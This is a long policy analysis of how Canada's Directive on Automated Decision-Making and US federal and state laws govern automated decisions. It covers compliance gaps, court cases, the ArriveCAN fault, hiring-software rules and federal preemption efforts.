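In February, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the Department of Homeland Security's January AI inventory. It found that the entries contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. The article added that the entries revealed little about how well the enforcement tools performed. An agency can fill in every field of an inventory without publishing any error rates.

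### When is AI "a principal basis"?

Much of this depends on the phrase "a principal basis". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, interpreted it in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded AI for evaluating applicants generally isn't high-impact, even though OMB presumes that employment decisions are. In OPM's reading, if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the justification for the decision is the official's own.

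The personnel office wanted to help agencies that it considered "overly cautious", and some probably were. Software that drafts a job advertisement doesn't need an impact assessment. But the office's argument depends on officials doing an independent review. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced radiologists, who didn't have 600 applications to get through.

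Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the guidance a generally positive step. He objected that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job, yet agencies could use it without following any of the minimum practices. Many agencies had reasoned the same way in their inventories. The Canadian directive avoids this problem because it also covers systems that only assist a decision.

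OMB's text is stricter than this reading. OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, and that risks arise even when AI "merely informs" one. The personnel office accepted that oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. Still, an agency could easily claim that its officials reviewed everything independently, and would find this hard to prove. A blind sample, like the one suggested for visa applications, would provide some evidence.

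There is no right to sue and OMB has applied little visible pressure, so the closest scrutiny has come from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (September 2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's watchdog had told it to set up an AI governance board, which OMB had required by July 2025, and to classify its high-impact uses better. The agency had identified no such uses in April, which now looks less reassuring.

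The same month, the tax inspector general found inconsistencies in how the Internal Revenue Service tracked its checks on the data behind high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Readers of the public inventory would have been unlikely to spot these inconsistencies, because doing so requires access to the agency's own records.

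## How is the Canadian directive enforced, and have departments followed it?

In Canada, the departments that run automated systems and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes the rules, do most of the checking for faults. People affected by a decision have no right to enforce the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, although courts and commissioners sometimes deal with the same problems under other laws. In the United States, inspectors general can examine an agency's files, so they find faults that readers of a public inventory would miss.

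### Who answers for a system

A programme's assistant deputy minister is well placed to answer for its system, because they know what the programme needs and can stop the system. But this often means that the person vouching for the system is the one who wanted it.

The directive requires senior approval only for Level III and IV systems. The immigration department had assessed seven systems by September 2023, all below Level III, so the directive didn't require its top civil servant to approve any of them.

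The 2023 text of the directive gave the Chief Information Officer of Canada, who works in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, three government-wide duties. These were to issue guidance, maintain the impact assessment tool, and work with other governments and sectors on common approaches. They didn't include checking whether departments complied. By October 2025, the Secretariat described the officer's staff as responsible for overseeing compliance. The same staff help departments interpret the tool's questionnaire and guide them through publication, and departments should be ready to show evidence for their answers if asked.

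This arrangement has a practical benefit, since staff who answer a department's questions early can catch mistakes while they are easy to fix. But it is awkward for a team to discipline a department over an assessment that the team helped complete.

The Secretariat also uses the Management Accountability Framework, its regular scoring of how well departments are run. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada reported a perfect score on the questions about the directive in *CIMM* (2023), a reply to the MP Matthew Green. During the third review, the Secretariat had described the framework as a way to check compliance with the directive's transparency rules. The score is therefore good evidence that the department published what it should have, but little evidence that the published answers were right or that the systems treated applicants fairly.

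### Has anyone been punished?

Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure it considers appropriate, within the limits of the Financial Administration Act, which governs how the federal government manages its money and staff. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat refers readers to its Framework for the Management of Compliance, which lists consequences for institutions and for individuals. The mild ones include extra training and closer reporting. In the most serious cases, the Board can restrict a department's authority, and an employee can lose their job.

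None of these is tied to a particular breach. A department that launches a system without an impact assessment doesn't face a fixed fine or an automatic order to switch it off. By contrast, an American agency that can't meet the minimum practices for a high-impact system must stop using it or get a waiver.

No sanction for breaching the directive seems to have become public. In September 2023 Green asked departments whether they or their staff had been found in breach of the directive, and what the consequences had been. The immigration department answered that neither it nor its staff had been. The Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, said that it had done no impact assessments and bought no AI or automated decision services since the directive's launch.

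The immigration department truthfully answered whether anyone had found a breach, but its answer would be more convincing if someone had been looking for breaches. Its main evidence was the management score.

The fourth review of the directive included a proposal to delete the section on consequences. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explained that the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy above the directive, already covered them. The penalties would still exist, but an assistant deputy minister who read only the directive would no longer see them.

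### Monitoring after the fourth review

Compliance was the first topic in the fourth review, and the stated goal was to "increase and verify" it. The Secretariat proposed four changes in late 2024:

- The assistant deputy minister would approve the impact assessment before publication, and again at each update.
- The same official would approve a compliance summary for the Secretariat before launch.
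- The Chief Information Officer would monitor how departments carry out the directive and recommend improvements to them.
- The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of the departments' reports.

The first two proposals probably survived in some form. The October 2025 guidance tells departments to "review, approve and update" their assessments under the directive, and the 2023 clause does not include the word "approve". The guidance also cites the clause number proposed for the summary. The Government of Canada listed stronger "senior-level accountability" among the amendments of 24 June 2025.

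There is less evidence on the other two. The October 2025 guidance mentions overseeing compliance, which fits a monitoring role. The government's list of AI milestones, which runs to 28 November 2025, includes no annual summary, but only five months had passed since the amendments, so its absence doesn't prove much.

A signature gives the signer a reason to read the assessment before it goes out and makes it harder to blame a junior analyst later. The annual summary would help outsiders more, because without it the signed summaries may stay inside government. Even under the proposal, the Chief Information Officer could only recommend action.

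### What an affected person can do

The Treasury Board issues the directive as an instruction to departments, so a department that ignores it hasn't broken a law that a client can sue under. In *Martineau*, a 1977 case about prison discipline, the Supreme Court of Canada similarly held that the penitentiary commissioner's directives were administrative instructions and not law.

The mother in the hardship-grant example could complain to the department and use any appeal the programme offers. After that, other law gives her three main routes:

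| Route | What it can achieve | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review in the Federal Court | The court can set the decision aside and send it back | Usually a 30-day deadline; no damages |
| Complaint to the Canadian Human Rights Commission | If the case reaches the tribunal, an order to end the discrimination, and compensation | Usually a one-year deadline; she must link the refusal to a protected characteristic |
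| Complaint to the Privacy Commissioner | An investigation and public findings | The Commissioner can recommend changes but not order them |

Most visa applicants can't complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, because the Canadian Human Rights Act generally protects only people who are lawfully in Canada, and citizens and permanent residents who are abroad. A Nigerian refused a visitor visa in Lagos, for example, is usually not covered. This is a serious gap because about half of the published impact assessments come from the immigration department.

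A complaint to the Privacy Commissioner suits the hardship-grant case well, because the Privacy Act requires departments to take all reasonable steps to keep the personal information they use in decisions accurate, up to date and complete. Last year's income is accurate but out of date. Even if the Commissioner found in the applicant's favour, the department would still have to agree to reopen her file.

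She could also use the directive indirectly in the Federal Court, through the doctrine of legitimate expectations. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that if a public authority makes a clear, unambiguous and unqualified promise about the procedure it will follow, fairness can require it to keep the promise. The Court found that published immigration guidelines had created a legitimate expectation.

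The refused grant applicant could argue that the process was unfair and the department must decide again. Under the government's published rule, people refused by a Level II system get a meaningful explanation. The grant system is Level II, and she got no explanation.

The argument is decent but unreliable. The doctrine protects procedures, so it can't get her the money. A government lawyer would also point out that phrases such as "where appropriate" and "as applicable" qualify several of the directive's promises. She also has to prove that the department didn't follow its rule. Mr Agraira lost his case partly because he couldn't show that officials had failed to follow their guidelines. If she never learned that a system was involved, she wouldn't know that there was a rule to rely on.

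### What the Federal Court has said about immigration software

In the best-known ruling, *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian citizen had applied for a work permit to start an elevator and escalator business in British Columbia. An officer refused him, doubting that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant argued that the department's use of Chinook, the tool that condenses visa files for officers, made the process unfair and the decision unreasonable.

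Justice Henry Brown dismissed the case. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but the evidence was that an officer had made the decision. The court had to decide whether that decision was fair and reasonable, and the use of AI was "irrelevant" to this. He wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

The judge's position has some merit. If the officer's reasons fit the evidence, sending the case back because a spreadsheet was involved would probably lead to the same refusal a year later. Applicants also keep their usual grounds of challenge, since a decision can be bad even if the software worked perfectly.

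But the reasoning depends heavily on the officer having made up their own mind, and an officer's name on a refusal doesn't prove that. If a condensed file leaves out an employer's letter, an officer who works only from that file might write reasons that look sensible, and a judge will catch the mistake only if the applicant's lawyer notices the omission. The judge also described the input as the work of artificial intelligence, whereas the department maintains that Chinook uses none.

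The directive played no real part in the ruling. The department doesn't treat Chinook as an automated decision system, so it had published no impact assessment that the applicant could have used as evidence. Whether the department is right depends on what Chinook does. Software that displays a file in a more convenient layout is probably outside the directive's scope, while software that helps an officer decide is within it, according to the Government of Canada.

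The department's record-keeping makes such cases harder to win. In a 2021 affidavit, an immigration official explained that the department doesn't keep officers' working spreadsheets in Chinook once the decision and reasons are in the main case system, so a judge can't see exactly what was on the officer's screen.

The court was more willing to intervene in *Barre v. Canada* (2022). The government had tried to take away two Somali women's refugee protection, claiming that they were really Kenyans who had entered on study permits. Its main evidence was a comparison of photographs, and the women suspected that facial recognition software had made the match. The government refused to disclose how it had found the photographs, relying on a Privacy Act exception for law enforcement, and the refugee tribunal accepted this. Justice Avvy Go set the tribunal's decision aside because it had let the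 government withhold this information without examining whether the exception applied.

The two cases can be reconciled by looking at what each decision relied on. In *Barre* the case against the women rested on the match, so they couldn't defend themselves without knowing where it came from. In *Haghshenas* the officer gave reasons that the judge could assess without knowing anything about the software. An applicant who wants a court to examine the software therefore needs to show that its output mattered to the result. The directive's rules on notice, explanation and record-keeping could give applicants that evidence if the department follows them.

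### Counting the assessments

Three public lists are useful for measuring compliance, but each counts something different.

| List | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments on the Open Government Portal | Systems that a department has decided the directive covers, and has assessed | 18 in April 2024, 22 by August 2024 |
| Tracking Automated Government register | Automated tools that researchers found in Canadian government, whatever their purpose | 303 in April 2024 |
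| Federal AI Register | AI systems that federal institutions use, develop or have tried | More than 400 in November 2025 |

Joanna Redden of Western University led the Tracking Automated Government register, which draws on news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation by researchers on the project, gives the figure of 303. About 95% of the tools were federal. They include facial recognition kiosks at airports, which the border agency said travellers use voluntarily.

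The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes the register as a way to show Canadians where and how the government uses AI. The register draws partly on the published assessments, so the two overlap.

Dividing 22 by 303 gives 7%, but that isn't a compliance rate, because the directive doesn't require an assessment for every tool. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reports the Treasury Board's response to a similar comparison, which was that an assessment is required where AI "can have significant impacts", such as when it helps make administrative decisions. That answer is fair but incomplete. A tool that forecasts crop yields needs no assessment, and neither does an old system that hasn't been significantly modified since 2020, or anything at the tax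 agency, which the directive doesn't cover.

But the answer doesn't show that departments had to publish only 22 assessments. About 288 of the 303 tools were federal. If one in ten of those were in scope, departments should have published about 29 assessments and had published 76% of them. If one in four were in scope, they should have published 72 and had published 31%. The 22 assessments would be full compliance only if about one tool in 13 was in scope. Neither the researchers nor the Secretariat has published the share of tools in scope, the figure that would settle the argument.

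The count can also miss systems that the directive covers. Three of the immigration department's seven assessments are for tools that the department says use no AI, including those that sort work permit applications by written rules. A register strictly limited to AI would leave these tools out.

A better test would take a random sample of, say, 50 systems from the federal register, apply the directive's five scope conditions to each, and count how many of those in scope have an assessment. A few people could do this in a month or two. It would help if register entries linked to the matching assessments, as Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, recommended in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. She remarked that assessments are meant to be on the government's portal "(and some are)".

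The dates of 13 assessments, from the immigration department's reply and the Open Government Portal, give a rough picture by year and department:

| Year of release | Immigration department | Other departments |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1: ArriveCAN's check of vaccination proof (Public Health Agency) |
| 2022 | 4 | 1: a mental health benefit (Veterans Affairs) |
| 2023 | 2, up to September | None in this group |
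| 2024 | Not in the reply, which dates from 2023 | 4: disability benefits (Veterans Affairs), a hiring pilot (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat), a pay assistant (Public Services and Procurement) and remote reporting (Canada Border Services Agency) |

The group is incomplete (it leaves out the employment insurance model, for example), but its earliest release came in August 2021, 16 months after new systems had to comply. The immigration department accounted for nearly half of the 22 assessments that the World Privacy Forum counted in August 2024. The department may automate more than others or be more careful about publishing. It gave the second explanation, telling Green that it had published more assessments than any other department or agency.

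The available impact levels are all low. Neither the employment insurance model nor any of the seven immigration systems reached Level III, so the directive's strongest safeguards have had very little use.

### ArriveCAN

Travellers entering Canada during the pandemic submitted health information through the ArriveCAN app. From July 2021, fully vaccinated travellers could upload proof and avoid quarantine. On 28 June 2022, the Canada Border Services Agency released an update with a fault that affected some people using Apple devices. The app told about 10,000 travellers to quarantine for 14 days, even though they had met every requirement. The agency fixed the fault on 20 July.

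Breaking quarantine could lead to a fine or prosecution, and someone who obeyed the instruction might have lost two weeks of work because of a software update. Anyone who phoned to object had to convince an official that the app was wrong, and for at least part of that time officials didn't know about the error.

The Privacy Commissioner found that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act by failing to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used about travellers was accurate. In February 2024 the Auditor General estimated that the wider project had cost $59.5 million. The agency had released 177 versions of the app, often with little or no record of testing.

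On 27 October 2021, eight months before the faulty update, the Public Health Agency of Canada published an impact assessment under the directive for the part of ArriveCAN that recognised proof of vaccination. If that part had been running since July, the assessment came out nearly four months after launch. At the time, the directive required departments to complete an assessment before launch but set no deadline for publishing it. The amendments of April 2023 added one.

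The directive could have prevented the error only if officials had acted on several of its requirements, and each was weak at the relevant point:

- The 2021 text required departments to test *data* for unintended bias, which wouldn't necessarily catch a coding mistake. The Secretariat later proposed adding the word "accuracy".
- Departments had to update the assessment when a system's functions or scope changed. A routine update that was supposed to change neither wouldn't trigger this.
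- Departments had to monitor outcomes, but the directive didn't say how often. A daily count of quarantine instructions to vaccinated travellers would probably have shown a jump within days.
- Below Level III, a system could decide without a human.

Responsibility was also split between the health agency, which published the assessment, and the border agency, which built and updated the app. Under the directive, one assistant deputy minister is supposed to answer for a system, but it isn't obvious which official that was in this case.

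The Privacy Commissioner made the formal finding about the error, after the event and under a statute rather than the directive. There is no sign that the Treasury Board imposed any consequence under the directive. However, a software fault at that scale was mainly a failure of ordinary testing, which the border agency should have done whether or not an algorithm was involved.

### The critics and the Secretariat

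Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* warned early on that compliance could be a problem, citing a report in the *Globe and Mail*. In February 2021 that newspaper described how the Department of National Defence had tried out two AI hiring services, Knockri and Plum, without an impact assessment. The directive probably didn't apply, because until April 2023 it covered only services to the public. After the directive was extended, the Secretariat planned a Knockri pilot for its own hiring and published the assessment on 28 February 2024, according to the Open Government Portal. The extension therefore made at least one difference that outsiders can check, although in that case the Secretariat was overseeing itself.

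The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a summary of consultations in 2022, reported that people outside government found too little public information to tell whether, or how, departments were meeting the requirements. They also said the government was inconsistent in how it reviewed the directive and consulted people on assessments. The Secretariat promised to check transparency through the management framework, to write guidelines on monitoring and reporting, and to require departments to revise published assessments periodically. The 2023 text includes that last requirement. In the same review, the staff report by Bitar and colleagues listed the timing of assessment releases among the directive's challenges.

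These replies mostly improve what departments report about themselves. The original complaint was that nobody else could verify the reports, and a management score that the public can't trace to evidence doesn't solve that problem. The proposed annual summary would have come closer to solving it.

The second criticism is that pressure to adopt AI will overwhelm whatever checking exists. Mark Carney's government plans to reduce operating spending partly by deploying AI at scale, and it appointed Evan Solomon as the first federal minister for AI. A commentary in Policy Options described the plan as more technology and potentially fewer humans. In an April 2026 Policy Options article, Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart connected the plan to the government's aim of cutting 28,000 jobs by 2029. They argued that staff with less time will check less, and that people who rely on the tools lose the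 skills they need to spot errors.

Their most relevant example is an application for permanent residence that the immigration department refused because the applicant's job duties didn't match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The department acknowledged using generative AI, and the tool had made up the duties. In its AI strategy, the department says that its tools for summarising and drafting documents don't refuse applications or recommend refusal, and it classes them as low risk. Tusikov and Haggart reply that the low-risk label is not much use if officers rely on what the tools produce.

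They are right, because the directive's scope doesn't depend on the risk label a department has chosen. The tool summarised a client's file for an eligibility decision, so the department should have completed the questionnaire for it before using it on real applications. If the tool was rated Level II or above, the applicant was entitled to an explanation of what it did and what data it used. That explanation would have exposed the invented job duties straight away, without a lawyer.

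Some of their other examples are weaker evidence about the directive. They blame three listeria deaths in 2024 on a federal algorithm that relied on bad data to choose which food plants to inspect, but it is debatable whether that choice counts as an administrative decision about a client. Quebec's troubled overhaul of social assistance is provincial, so the federal directive does not cover it. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which wrongly accused about 450,000 people of welfare fraud, shows how badly automated decisions can go, but it had no equivalent of the Canadian questionnaire.

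The Government of Canada presents AI adoption and safeguards as compatible. Its *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* credits AI models with speeding up more than 7 million routine cases, leaving officers more time for complex ones. It also promotes an assistant for staff who deal with the federal pay backlog. That backlog was largely caused by Phoenix, an automated pay system that was supposed to save $70 million a year and has cost $4.34 billion to fix so far. The assistant has an impact assessment, released on 18 April 2024, according to the Open Government Portal. The government's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to read the directive before they adopt AI.

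Reminders like this help officials who already want to comply. The harder case is a manager with a backlog and a shrinking staff who has to decide whether a new summarising tool "assists" a decision. If she concludes that it doesn't, she doesn't have to complete the questionnaire, go through peer review or publish anything on the portal. The Secretariat would learn of the tool only if the department listed it somewhere or an applicant complained. The simplest remedy would be for the Secretariat, or better the Auditor General, to pick some of these tools at random each year and ask departments why they decided the directive didn't apply.

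## Which laws cover automated decisions by private companies?

If a shop chain uses software to choose its staff, Canada's directive doesn't apply, because it binds only federal departments. The Blueprint covers the company, but only as advice. Any binding rules come from other laws, which vary widely from place to place.

Suppose a woman applies for a job as a stock manager at a large retail chain. Software ranks the 400 applicants and passes the top 40 to a recruiter. It has misread the dates on her CV and recorded two years of experience instead of twelve, so she comes 180th. She gets a rejection email that night, and nobody at the company has opened her file. This is what she could demand under the main laws aimed at such software:

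| Place | Before the decision | After the rejection | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice, which can be a public posting | Within 30 days, a description of the software's role; correction of wrong data | Yes, if "commercially reasonable" |
| California, from January 2027 | Detailed notice, including how the software works | On request, how it processed her data and what it produced | Often none for hiring |
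| New York City | Notice and a published bias audit | No explanation of the result | None |
| Quebec | Nothing until the company tells her the result | On request, the data used, the reasons and the main factors; correction of wrong data | A chance to put her case to someone who can review it |
| Ontario | A statement in the job advertisement | No explanation of the result | None |

In most other places she has to rely on general discrimination law, which helps only if she suspects that her age, race or another protected trait played a part. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Such a case could change how vendors test their products, but the stock manager still wouldn't learn that a machine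 had misread her dates.

### Credit refusals

People refused a car loan by a bank's software have had rights for decades under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must tell applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also give them the specific main reasons for a refusal, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The lender can give "length of employment" as a reason, but not "You did not reach our qualifying score."

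If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the company that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, she also gets the score and the key factors that lowered it.

Both laws apply whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision, so there is no need to settle what counts as AI. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, told lenders that using a complex model did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for their decisions. As with other after-the-fact explanations, though, the stated reason may not exactly match the real one.

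Lenders' duties survived the change of administration, but enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's chief legal officer told staff to halve the number of examinations and leave more to the states. Borrowers can still bring their own lawsuits against lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which matters more when the regulator is less active.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act might also help job applicants. Before an employer rejects an applicant based on an outside company's background report, it must give her a copy. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that such reports can include algorithmic scores of workers, but it withdrew the advice in May 2025. In January 2026 two job seekers sued the hiring software company Eightfold, arguing that its scores are such reports. If courts accepted that argument, applicants could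 see errors such as wrong dates before being rejected, without any new AI law.

### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024, but it never took effect. For "high-risk" systems, the law required companies to run risk management programmes, complete impact assessments and take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, a term the Blueprint also uses. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it.

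On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act, which had passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), attributed the change to worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. Davis Polk, another firm, noted that the new act drops the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of reasonable care. It keeps the requirements for notice, disclosure after an unfavourable decision, correction and human review.

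Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. For example, a ranking that keeps someone off the shortlist qualifies.

If the chain rejected the applicant on 15 January 2027, it would have until 14 February to describe the decision and the software's part in it. She could then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. She could correct the dates, since they are facts, but not her score, because the act excludes scores, predictions and opinions from correction.

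The act is weaker on giving applicants reasons. A human reviewer must be able to understand the main factors behind the output, but the text doesn't expressly give the applicant a right to know those factors. She might learn that the software used "employment history from your CV" but not that it had counted two years. The attorney general must write rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, which could close the gap.

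The definition of human review is much better than the Blueprint's. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, be trained to do the review, look at the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". But a company has to provide this review only where it is commercially reasonable. A chain that had rejected 360 people for one job might well argue that reviewing them all was not commercially reasonable.

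The act also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read. The applicant would probably have no rights under the act if the recruiter used a tool that shortened her CV and left out ten years of her experience. The directive could cover the same tool if a Canadian department used it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is very little for a law covering seven areas of life. However, people who suffer discrimination keep their existing right to sue. In those cases fault is divided proportionally between the developer and the user of the software, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

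Businesses and consumer groups both disliked the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies needed at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise isn't binding and doesn't define those terms. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says it and two other groups asked for stronger rules. The Chamber has a point about timing. The attorney general's promise should also worry the stock manager, since a misread date is neither egregious nor intentional.

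### California

California's rules come from its privacy law, so they cover only companies that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or make most of their money from selling or sharing personal data. The retail chain would be covered. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), by the Washington director of the privacy association IAPP, compares these rules with Colorado's and finds that technology must meet a much higher bar to be covered in California.

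The software has to "substantially replace" human decision-making. It doesn't do so if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The chain could say that its recruiter does all this, but that would be true only for the 40 people on the shortlist. The applicant wasn't on it, so she would have a good argument that the software alone rejected her.

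If the rules apply, she gets more information than she would in Colorado. Before the decision, the company must give her a notice explaining what affects the output and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, she can ask about the system's logic, what output it produced about her and how the company used that output. The notice requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Littler, an employment law firm, employers must also assess the risks of such systems.

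California also comes closest to the Blueprint on opting out. A business must let people opt out or let them appeal to someone who can reverse the result. Hiring software is exempt from this requirement if it only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Software that regularly misread dates would arguably not work for its purpose, but the applicant would have to find that out first. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that regulators had narrowed the rules considerably to cut business costs, but accepted that Californians would still have more protection than people in most states.

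Other California rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated tools. A similar Illinois law, in force since January 2026, also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies on publicity rather than individual rights. It requires an independent bias audit of a hiring tool every year. The employer must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the basic requirements.

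The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and is the closest equivalent in American law to the public report on disparities that the Blueprint recommended. It doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum passing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

Few employers have published the bias audits and notices that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audits and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some didn't use automated decision tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell an employer with no tool from one that has decided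 its tool doesn't count.

The city's enforcement hasn't helped much. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined it over the two years to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for compliance staff, reports that his auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city's own review had found one. The Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that applicants often don't know that AI is screening them. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find offenders, because applicants can't complain about a missing notice for software they don't know about.

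### Bills named after the Blueprint

Some state politicians have borrowed the Blueprint's name for very different proposals. A bill for a "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights", first introduced in 2023, closely follows the Blueprint's five principles. In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an AI bill of rights that is mostly about chatbots, children and deepfakes.

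| Blueprint principle | New York bill | Florida proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Yes | Ban on AI posing as a licensed therapist |
| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Only through inspections of insurers' models |
| Data privacy | Yes | Limits on sharing what people type into AI systems |
| Notice and explanation | Yes, including how and why a system affected an outcome | Notice when someone is talking to AI |
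| Human alternatives | Yes | Insurers can't deny a claim on AI's word alone |

Neither the Florida proposal nor the New York bill had become law by the start of 2026. The Florida proposal would not help the stock manager, because she never had a conversation with the software. It does contain one firm rule on insurance claims that the Blueprint lacks. The New York bill would give her nearly everything the Blueprint lists, but courts would have to work out what a right as broad as "safe and effective systems" requires of a retailer.

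### Federal attempts to override the states

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions by companies, and the federal government has spent much of the past two years trying to stop states from making their own. In mid-2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

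The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, followed in July with a proposed policy statement. It suggested that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

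EPIC has opposed each of these steps, arguing that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is basically right, because an executive order directs federal officials, and only a statute, a valid regulation or a court ruling can displace state law. But the threat of lawsuits and lost funding can push states to change their laws without any legal victory. Colorado rewrote its act before a court had ruled on either suit.

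In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a narrower draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft was aimed at laws on AI development. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws or rules for those who use AI.

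That distinction preserves most of the stock manager's protections. Colorado makes the employer responsible for notice, correction and human review, and New York City makes the employer responsible for the audit. The part of Colorado's act that might be at risk is the developer's duty to tell the employer about a tool's known limitations, which a court could read as risk transparency. Without that duty, the retailer might never learn that the software handles some date formats poorly.

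In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. As of 29 November 2026, none of these proposals had become law. Democrats will control the House from January, so a sweeping federal override of state laws looks less likely than it did a year ago.

### The Canadian act that lapsed

In June 2022, Canada's government proposed a law for companies, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a larger privacy bill, Bill C-27. The act excluded federal institutions, so it would have played roughly the same role for businesses as the directive does for federal departments.

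The bill would have required whoever was responsible for a "high-impact" system to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, monitor whether those measures worked, publish a plain-language description, and tell the minister if the system was likely to cause serious harm. The largest fines would have been the greater of C$25 million and 5% of global revenue. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 the government proposed a list of seven kinds of high-impact system, including those used in hiring.

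Critics objected that the government had consulted too few people before introducing the bill, that the bill left too much to regulations, and that the minister in charge of promoting the AI industry would also regulate it. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including this one. Evan Solomon, the AI minister since May 2025, has said he wants less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

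The act would have put duties on the retailer and its supplier, but it would have given the rejected applicant no rights. Another part of the same bill, meant to replace the federal privacy law for business, included a right to an explanation. That part defined an automated decision system much as the directive does. For job applicants, however, it covered only federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines, so it would not have applied to the retailer.

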